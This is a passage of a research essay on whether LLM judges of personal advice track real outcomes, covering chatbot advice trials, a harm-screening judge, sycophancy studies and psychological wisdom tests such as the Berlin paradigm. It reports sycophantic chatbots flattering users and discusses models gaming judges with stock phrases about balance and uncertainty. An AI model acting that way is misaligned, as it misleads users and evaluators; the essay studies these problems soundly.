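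The advice may still have been good. The trial compared it with a pleasant conversation, and no group received advice from a person, so nobody knows whether a sensible friend would have done better in 20 minutes. The well-being score was also very stable, correlating at 0.89 or more between sessions. Good advice on a job application might have improved someone's chances without raising such a general score.

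The trial could detect small effects, though. When the chatbot had people's personal details, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not, and their well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher. Even so, the people whose details it had did no better than the hobby group.

People who said they had followed the advice also reported greater improvements in well-being than those who hadn't, but the difference was at least as large in the hobby group, so it doesn't show that the advice itself helped. Acting on any suggestion may do people good, or people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to improve. Some may have reported both because they thought the researchers expected it, and the trial has no independent record of what anyone did.

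### A judge that screened for harm

To protect participants, the researchers built a judge that checked every reply before it reached them. They first used GPT-4 to generate about 6,700 examples of advice on medicine, mental health, relationships and careers, meant to range from level 0 (safe) to level 4 (severely harmful). Qualified professionals, including clinicians, counsellors and career coaches, wrote the rubrics and rated the examples. Two professionals rated each example, and a third stepped in if their ratings were more than one level apart.

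The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on these ratings. It identified the exact level of harm in 70% of test examples, compared with 20% expected from guessing. When it only had to separate safe advice from harmful advice, it was right 96% of the time. The same model scored 77% on that task without the training, and GPT-4o scored 93%.

The 96% comes from an easier test that left out level 2, the middle of the scale, which made up a fifth of the original test examples. If the judge had only guessed on those examples, its accuracy on the full test would have been 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 87%.

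The professionals also disagreed a lot. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.35 for medical advice, 0.25 for careers, 0.23 for relationships and 0.11 for mental health. These kappas are unweighted, so they may exaggerate how far apart the professionals were. The researchers discounted the raters who agreed least with others and dropped more than 400 examples on which the ratings still differed widely. The 96% figure therefore applies to fairly clear cases. It may be enough for a safety filter, but it is weak evidence of how the judge handles advice on which clinicians disagree.

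During the trial, the chatbot wrote a new reply whenever the judge flagged one. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and classed some of them, equal to 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages, as potentially harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. These figures exclude harmful replies that the judge did not flag, because the researchers reviewed only the flagged ones.

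Even a perfect judge of harm could not have predicted who would benefit, because nearly all the advice passed as safe. On average, that advice improved well-being no more than a chat about hobbies. Both answers to the council worker would probably pass as safe too. No participant saw the flagged replies, so the trial can't show whether they would have led to worse outcomes.

### Ratings, following and benefit

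Right after the conversation, participants rated how concrete, safe and surprising the advice was and how valuable it was for themselves and others. They also said whether they intended to follow it. Intention was the strongest predictor of whether they later reported following it, and more surprising advice was also followed more often. The other ratings had no detectable effect.

Perceived value may still matter. Luettgau and colleagues analysed all the ratings together, so if people intended to follow advice because they found it valuable, their analysis would show an effect for intention alone. The result for surprise is easier to interpret, though it is only a correlation. Advice can change what people do only if it contains something they weren't already planning, and the polished answer to the council worker contains little that she wouldn't have thought of.

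The researchers also had GPT-4o grade the chatbot's replies for sycophancy. The overall grade didn't reliably predict whether people followed the advice, but in an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery. The researchers don't report testing whether participants' ratings or the sycophancy grades predicted a change in well-being.

Whether people follow advice is a poor measure of whether it helps them. In a common type of experiment, people make an estimate, hear an adviser's and then revise their own. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found that people moved 48% of the way towards the estimates of advisers they believed were good and 32% towards those of advisers they believed were poor. The adviser's perceived accuracy predicted how far people moved, but the actual accuracy of the advice did not.

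### Advice that seemed better than it was

The benefit of advice is easier to measure in a game with a score. In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) ran a series of studies with 8,693 participants, mostly using a game called Word Scramble. Players have 60 seconds to find as many words as they can in a grid of 16 letters.

*Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, describes the main experiment. One hundred people played six rounds of a game and wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people also played six rounds, and some of them read a randomly chosen adviser's tips after the first round. Those who got advice did better than those who didn't. The best players' advice helped no more than anyone else's, but the people who received it thought it had helped them more, even though they didn't know how well their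 adviser had played. An experiment with darts had similar results.

To find out why the best players' advice seemed better, two research assistants coded each piece for seven properties, including how authoritative, articulate and actionable it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was and how much they thought they had improved, but it did not correlate with how much they actually improved.

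A judge that scored advice by its number of suggestions would have agreed with these players' ratings but been useless for picking advice that worked. A language model could plausibly judge this way, since GPT-4 tended to favour detail in Szymanski and colleagues' study.

The comparison has limits. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, notes that players might have used more suggestions with more time to absorb them. The studies also concern advice on how to do something, whereas the council worker wants to know what to do. Her question has no score, so her impression of the advice could be further from its real value than the players' was. It could also be closer, since she knows her own circumstances.

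### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied repeated use in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, because one conversation may be too little to affect anybody's life. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that agreement could do damage. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, with the same instructions on tone.

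People found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and more understanding than the other two, and they intended more strongly to act on its advice. Yet they ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people. The three chatbots did not differ in their effect on users' emotional well-being.

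Users rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one, but it left them less satisfied with their social lives. A developer who chose between the two by helpfulness ratings would therefore pick the sycophantic one. The difference in satisfaction was small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than one of the trial's main outcomes. It is also uncertain whether the sycophantic advice was worse for people. An analysis of the replies found them more self-focused and less considerate of others, but some users may have had good reason to be dissatisfied with their friends.

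The results also complicate the findings of short-term experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a relationship. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less, compared with the neutral chatbot.

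In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent and useful they found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. A judge fitted to first-day ratings might therefore match fifth-day ratings less well, even if the quality of the advice stayed the same.

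### A well-being app for students

The most favourable result comes from a trial of Flourish, an app with a chatbot that suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about half of 486 students at three US institutions to use the app and put the rest on a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive emotion than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations, and their loneliness, sense of belonging and resilience had improved more. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

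Two of the six researchers work for the app's maker and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who recruited the students and collected the data, report no conflict of interest. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, which makes the result easier to check.

The waiting list is a bigger problem than the shares. Students knew whether they had the app, and some may have felt better just because they were doing something about their well-being. Luettgau and colleagues' hobby group controlled for part of this effect, and their trial found no lasting benefit, but the trials also differed in length. The students' app also included reminders, badges and exercises, so their results can't show whether any particular reply from the chatbot was good.

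### Has anyone tested judges against outcomes?

No published study seems to have tested whether a judge's scores for individual pieces of advice predict how the recipients fared later. Judges are still usually checked for agreement with people, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) notes. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guidelines for reporting on judges, also mentions checking performance on a later task, but for scores that developers use in training. Kumar and colleagues complain that most evaluations of advice emphasise surface qualities such as fluency or empathy over likely long-term benefit.

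Several studies of counselling come close:

- In *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), a judge read the last six turns of crisis-line conversations and scored how well each had ended. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with a separate signal of whether the texter had disengaged. But the judge was reading how the conversation ended, not predicting what happened to the texter afterwards.
- *Beyond Reflection* (2026) compared counsellors' behaviour, as labelled by Gemini, with clients' ratings and with the change in their distress during the session. The labels described what counsellors did, not how good it was, and the session was also the end of the follow-up.
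- Chen and Wu (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, used models to rate therapists' empathy and also to measure the clients' outcomes from the same transcripts. An error that the models made on both sides could look like a link between them.

Luettgau and colleagues came closest in timing, because they compared GPT-4o's grades with what people reported weeks later. But GPT-4o graded sycophancy, stakes and the amount of advice, while people reported whether they had followed the advice.

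### How such a test could work

Researchers would recruit people facing real decisions and record what each hopes to achieve. Several models would answer each person's question, and a judge model, a group of lay raters and a group of professionals would all score the answers before the person saw any of them. The researchers would then toss a coin to decide which of two safe answers, scored differently by the judge, the person received. Without the coin toss, scores and outcomes could be correlated just because easy problems led to both high-scoring answers and good outcomes.

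The most useful pairs of answers would be those on which the judge and the average human rater disagree, because when both prefer the same answer, a good result supports them equally. If they agree on 80% of pairs, only a fifth of a random sample could show whether the judge's preferences predict outcomes better than the raters' do, so researchers should seek out disagreements. They should also rewrite some answers to match in length and tone. Otherwise, a better outcome might come from warmer wording that persuaded more people to act.

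For the council worker, the outcomes might include whether a doctor had examined her father, whether she had kept her pension, how close she was to her stated aim, and how her father thought things had gone. Interviewers who didn't know which answer she had received could ask about these after a month, six months and a year. The analysis should include everyone who received an answer, whether or not they followed it, because comparing people who followed advice with people who didn't can easily mislead, as Luettgau and colleagues' hobby group shows.

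The main obstacle to these trials is the number of people they need. Suppose the choice of answer changes what one person in five does, and those people end up half a standard deviation better off. The average benefit across everyone is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 standard deviations. A trial with two equal groups needs about 31.4 / *d*² people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of 0.1, that is about 3,140 people.

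Measuring the same outcome beforehand reduces the number of people required to 1 − *r*² of the original, where *r* is the correlation between the earlier and later scores. Luettgau and colleagues' well-being scores correlated at 0.89, which would reduce the number to about a fifth, or some 650 people. But whether a decision turned out well can't be measured beforehand, so the outcomes closest to the purpose of advice would still need the larger sample.

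Researchers also can't knowingly give people bad advice, so they would have to compare answers that are all acceptable. Judges are least consistent when answers are this close in quality. A null result might mean that the judge can't recognise better advice, or that neither answer was much better than the other.

Starting with existing data would be cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute could have a judge score the advice in its transcripts and check the scores against changes in well-being. Participants shaped their own conversations, though, so a correlation wouldn't prove that better advice caused the change. Judges could also score the 100 pieces of Word Scramble advice. If about half of the 2,085 players received advice, each piece reached only about ten people, too few to measure its benefit precisely. But comparing all the players who got high-scoring advice with all those who got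 low-scoring advice would show whether judges, like the players, mistake more advice for better advice.

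## Psychological tests of wisdom as a reference for judges

Trials that follow people after they receive advice are slow and need many participants. Psychologists who study wisdom have a quicker method. They give each participant a difficult life problem, record the response, and have trained raters score the transcript against written criteria. If these scores measure wisdom, a language-model judge that reproduced them would be matching a standard closer to wise advice than a reader's overall preference is.

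### The Berlin wisdom paradigm

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin developed the best-established test of this kind. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, define wisdom as expert knowledge about the conduct and meaning of life, used for both personal and collective well-being. Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, gave the test to 170 Austrian adults, 47 of whom other people had nominated as particularly wise. To save money, they had raters score only the answers of these 47 and of 47 others similar in age and gender. The test has five steps:

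1. The participant practises thinking aloud.
2. An interviewer presents a problem about nobody in particular. In this study, it was that people looking back sometimes realise they have not achieved what they once wanted to. What could a person consider and do?
3. The participant answers aloud. In *Wisdom and value orientations*, which used the same problem, people first had ten minutes to think.
4. Ten trained students, two for each of five criteria, read the transcript. They rate it from 1 (very little correspondence to an ideal response) to 7 (very strong correspondence).
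5. The researchers combine the ten ratings into one wisdom score.

Participants don't know the criteria, or that the test is about wisdom.

| Criterion | What raters look for | Correlation between the two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Knowledge of human nature, relationships and how people develop | 0.68 |
| Procedural knowledge | Strategies for dealing with life problems | 0.72 |
| Life context | How a person's age and circumstances affect the problem | 0.47 |
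| Relativism of values | Acceptance that people and cultures value different things | 0.61 |
| Uncertainty | Awareness that life is unpredictable, and constructive ways of handling that | 0.53 |

The total score had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85. This statistic, which is different from Krippendorff's alpha, measures how consistent a total made up of several ratings is. With ten ratings, it takes an average correlation *r* of only about 0.36 between any two of them to reach 0.85:

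10*r* / (1 + 9*r*) = 0.85

Much of the reliability therefore comes from averaging the ratings, which again makes them easier for a judge to match. Glück and colleagues note that other studies found closer agreement between raters, and suspect that middle-aged academics are better raters than students.

### One answer scored on the five criteria

The plain answer to the council worker advises her to ask for leave or shorter hours instead of resigning, have a doctor find out why her father keeps falling, check her pension, and ask him whether he wants her to live with him. It is strongest on procedural knowledge because it turns an either-or choice into a series of steps. It handles uncertainty well because it identifies what she doesn't know and lets her keep her job while she finds out. It shows some factual knowledge about falls and about the possibility that a father may not want his daughter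 to move in.

The answer is weaker on relativism of values. It includes a question about what the father wants, but not the point that one daughter might reasonably put her work first and another her father. It offers almost nothing on life context, and omits that a woman of 52 who gives up a job after nineteen years may never find a similar one.

A vote on which answer is better would record only whether the plain one won, while the five scores would also show what to add to it. Voters may also be looking for other things. In *Language Model Council* (2024), language-model judges most often preferred one answer to a personal dilemma over another because it was more actionable, followed by more comprehensive and more detailed. People in the same study most often described the best answer as emotionally intelligent, actionable and clear. Being actionable overlaps with procedural knowledge,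 but none of these reasons concerns uncertainty or differences in values.

The criteria don't cover the recommendation itself. An answer that told the council worker to resign tomorrow could score well if it first discussed her age, her values and the unknown cause of the falls. This matters less in the original test, where nobody will act on the participant's answer.

### Measures of wise reasoning

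Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, scores people on a narrower set of habits as they think aloud about social conflicts, including some from letters to the advice column Dear Abby. Robson's BBC article *Dear AI* lists these habits as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, seeing how things might change, considering several perspectives, searching for compromise and seeking a resolution. People with higher scores tend to report happier relationships and greater life satisfaction, and the scores predict well-being better than IQ alone.

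For the article, Grossmann's assistants scored GPT-4's and Claude Opus's answers to the same kind of letter. Both models are now several generations old. One letter came from a newly married woman whose husband insists that they go to bed at the same time. GPT-4 recommended an open discussion, a compromise on bedtimes and perhaps counselling. Many readers would probably have approved of this answer. It got two points out of three for change, compromise and resolution, but zero for intellectual humility and zero for considering perspectives. It had called the husband's behaviour controlling based only on the wife's account. Grossmann described the exercise as "quick and dirty", so the scores are only an illustration.

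Another test scores advice directly. In *Resting state default mode network is associated with wise advising*, people gave advice on four life dilemmas, and two trained raters scored each piece from 0 to 4 on humility, flexibility and perspective-taking. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.92 for the mean of the two raters, which corresponds to about 0.46 to 0.85 for a single rater. *Stronger resting-state neural oscillations associated with wiser advising* cites a study in which such scores predicted clinical psychologists' ratings of the advice's potential to prevent suicide. This is some evidence of validity, although it compares one set of ratings with another.

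### Johnson and colleagues on choosing between strategies

Grossmann also co-wrote *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), which applies this research to AI. It argues that wisdom is for intractable problems, which people can't solve by calculation because their values conflict or they can't assign probabilities to what might happen.

They divide wisdom into two layers. Object-level strategies produce possible answers. Many are rules of thumb, such as "family comes first" or "never give up a secure job", and those two give the council worker opposite advice. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones in three ways:

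- They seek missing inputs, such as the cause of the falls.
- They resolve conflicts between rules by asking which fits this case.
- They check whether the result is plausible. "Family comes first" would fail this check if her father dreads having her move in.

Johnson and colleagues think current AI is weaker at this second layer, which includes humility, deferring to people who know more, imagining different ways events could unfold, and balancing people's interests.

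On this account, the same advice could come from careful selection or from a rule that happened to fit. According to the article, a human judge may like an output for the wrong reasons. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't fully solve the problem, because models can invent explanations that don't match how they reached an answer.

Johnson and colleagues suggest measuring wisdom in AI by starting with the wise-reasoning tasks used on people. Researchers would write new, more detailed versions, because the published ones are probably in the models' training data. Human raters, such as experts, would score the reasoning on criteria fixed in advance, or other models could do so "if their scores converge". The tests should include decisions that AI agents may face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Johnson and colleagues conclude, however, that no test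 can replace real-world experience and that developers should introduce such systems slowly.

Johnson and colleagues presumably mean convergence with human raters, since they cite a study that compared models with people. Convergence among models alone would be a poor safeguard because judges often share errors.

### Models that score wise reasoning

In *Shadows of wisdom*, Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) had GPT-4 and other models look for intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and the search for compromise in stories that 347 Canadian and American adults told about a conflict at work. The models agreed with expert coders more than 80% of the time, and the median kappa for the best models was 0.80. The models did somewhat worse on intellectual humility.

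This is as good as the agreement between the two human raters in Reese and colleagues' study of replies to people with psychosis. But Stavropoulos and colleagues' texts were people's accounts of their own conflicts, which are very different from advice written by a chatbot. The short-story judge described earlier matched readers on one collection of stories but not on another, so *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* recommends checking a judge against people on the kind of text it will grade. No published study seems to have used the Berlin criteria to compare a judge's scores for advice with those of trained raters.

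Recognising that a quality is present is easier than judging how well somebody uses it. The University of Waterloo's *AI Coder*, which uses GPT-4o to code texts, marks features as present or absent. In its example, a person who wonders whether there is more going on than they have heard counts as recognising the limits of their knowledge. A chatbot could add a sentence expressing that doubt to any answer.

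### Stock phrases about balance and uncertainty

Models already often produce such sentences. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) found frequent expressions of uncertainty in more than half the answers from each of four models. The polished answer to the council worker could gain points for relativism of values just by telling her there is no wrong decision.

Describing oneself as humble is also different from reasoning well. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared models with human experts on disability assessments. The models averaged 41.4 on a questionnaire about intellectual humility and the experts averaged 29.0, but the models' decisions were no more consistent with their own ratings of how well the person functioned than the experts' were. Humility scores didn't predict consistency among the experts either.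 However, these scores came from self-descriptions, and trained raters might have given lower ones.

Evidence that people find the Berlin test hard to fake may not apply to a model trained to raise a judge's scores. Glück and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people to give a wise response lowered some participants' scores. In their own study, even the people nominated as wise averaged only 3.17 out of 7. But those people had one attempt and didn't know the criteria, while a model in training would get thousands of attempts, with a score after each.

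Some scoring methods would make this worse. *Modeling Wise Decision Making* (2025) calculates a wisdom score by matching linguistic markers in people's answers and applying 21 rules to the results, so a model could learn to include those markers in its answers.

A stricter rubric would give credit for uncertainty only where it changes the advice. "Nobody can know what the future holds" would earn nothing. "Find out why he falls before you resign" would earn full marks, even though it never uses the word "uncertain". Researchers could test a judge by adding a paragraph of general remarks about balance to the polished answer. If the answer then scored higher, the judge would be responding to the phrases.

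### Whose idea of wisdom

Trained raters may also agree because they learned the same ideal from the same manual. In *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom*, raters scored answers to one life problem on the Berlin criteria and again on criteria drawn from Chinese ideas of wisdom. The student raters agreed acceptably on every criterion except one of the Chinese ones, "spirituality of disengagement", which the Berlin test doesn't include. The researchers then recruited a psychology professor and a publisher's editor, both in their thirties, whose ratings of that criterion had an alpha of 0.83. So a quality that looks unmeasurable with one group of raters may be measurable with another.

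Traditions overlap a good deal in what they count as wisdom. Johnson and colleagues find that the main psychological models of wisdom agree on humility, sensitivity to context, balancing interests and combining perspectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) notes that the Confucian *Analects* and the *Daodejing* also connect wisdom with knowing one's own ignorance. But people can share a list of virtues and still weigh them differently. A rater who believes that children must care for their parents might see relativism of values in the council worker's case as an excuse. Using raters from several cultures and reporting each group's scores separately would at least show where this happens.

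### What the Berlin scores predict

Reliable scores may still not measure wisdom. Glück and colleagues compared the Berlin scores with three questionnaires on which people describe their own wisdom, and found correlations of only 0.23 to 0.30. Random error explains little of this weakness, since correcting the 0.25 correlation with one questionnaire for unreliability in both tests raises it to just 0.29. The Berlin scores were also unrelated to empathy (−0.01), though many people would expect a wise adviser to be empathetic.

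The questionnaires may be the weaker measure, since wise people are unlikely to call themselves wise. Nominations avoid that problem. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen nominee would outscore a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 64% of the time. The difference in scores fell just short of significance once the researchers controlled for education and vocabulary, and some nominators hardly knew their nominees.

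The link Grossmann found between test scores and well-being is more encouraging, but it concerns the people who took the test and doesn't show that others would do better by following their advice. The link may also depend on people using the same habits at home that they show in the laboratory, and a chatbot that writes in the same way has no home life in which to use them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jason Swartwood argues that wisdom is an ideal of how people ought to decide, so experiments alone can't define it, and that psychologists are measuring something else. A developer could accept this and still use the psychologists' criteria to find advice that ignores the person's age or other people's wishes, but it would be harder to justify calling the total a wisdom score.

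### Can a text be wise?

Ardelt (2004), in *Wisdom as Expert Knowledge System*, argues that the term "wisdom" should be reserved for wise people, and that the Berlin tasks mainly assess intellectual knowledge. A clever person may speak wisely about a stranger's regrets but handle their own badly. *The Complex Relations Between Wisdom and Significant Life Learning* tries to include conduct by having raters score whether people acted on their ideas and whether doing so benefited themselves and others. But the raters worked from participants' own accounts, so they were still scoring what people said about their conduct.

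Philosophers disagree about how much conduct matters to wisdom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts by Stephen Grimm and Cheng-hung Tsai that require a wise person to live well. Other accounts require only a commitment to living well. Dennis Whitcomb rejects both conditions. He imagines someone who knows how to live well but is too depressed to want to, and says he would take that person's advice to heart.

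On Grimm's and Tsai's accounts, a chatbot presumably can't be wise, because it has no life to live well. But the council worker needs sound advice, and Whitcomb's example suggests that an adviser can give it without living by it. So a judge can reasonably look for wisdom in the advice itself.

A single answer may still be too little evidence of wisdom. Several philosophers hold that wisdom requires understanding, and that someone who merely accepted other people's word on how to live couldn't be a wise adviser. A good answer to the council worker could simply repeat advice that suited someone else. Researchers could learn more by changing one fact in her message at a time and asking again. If doctors had already traced her father's falls to an illness that will get worse, advice to find the cause would be useless, and a good adviser would turn to the care he will need in a year. If he had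 asked her not to come, the advice should change again. A judge could score the whole set of answers, giving credit for changing the advice when the new fact matters and for keeping it the same when only her father's name changes.
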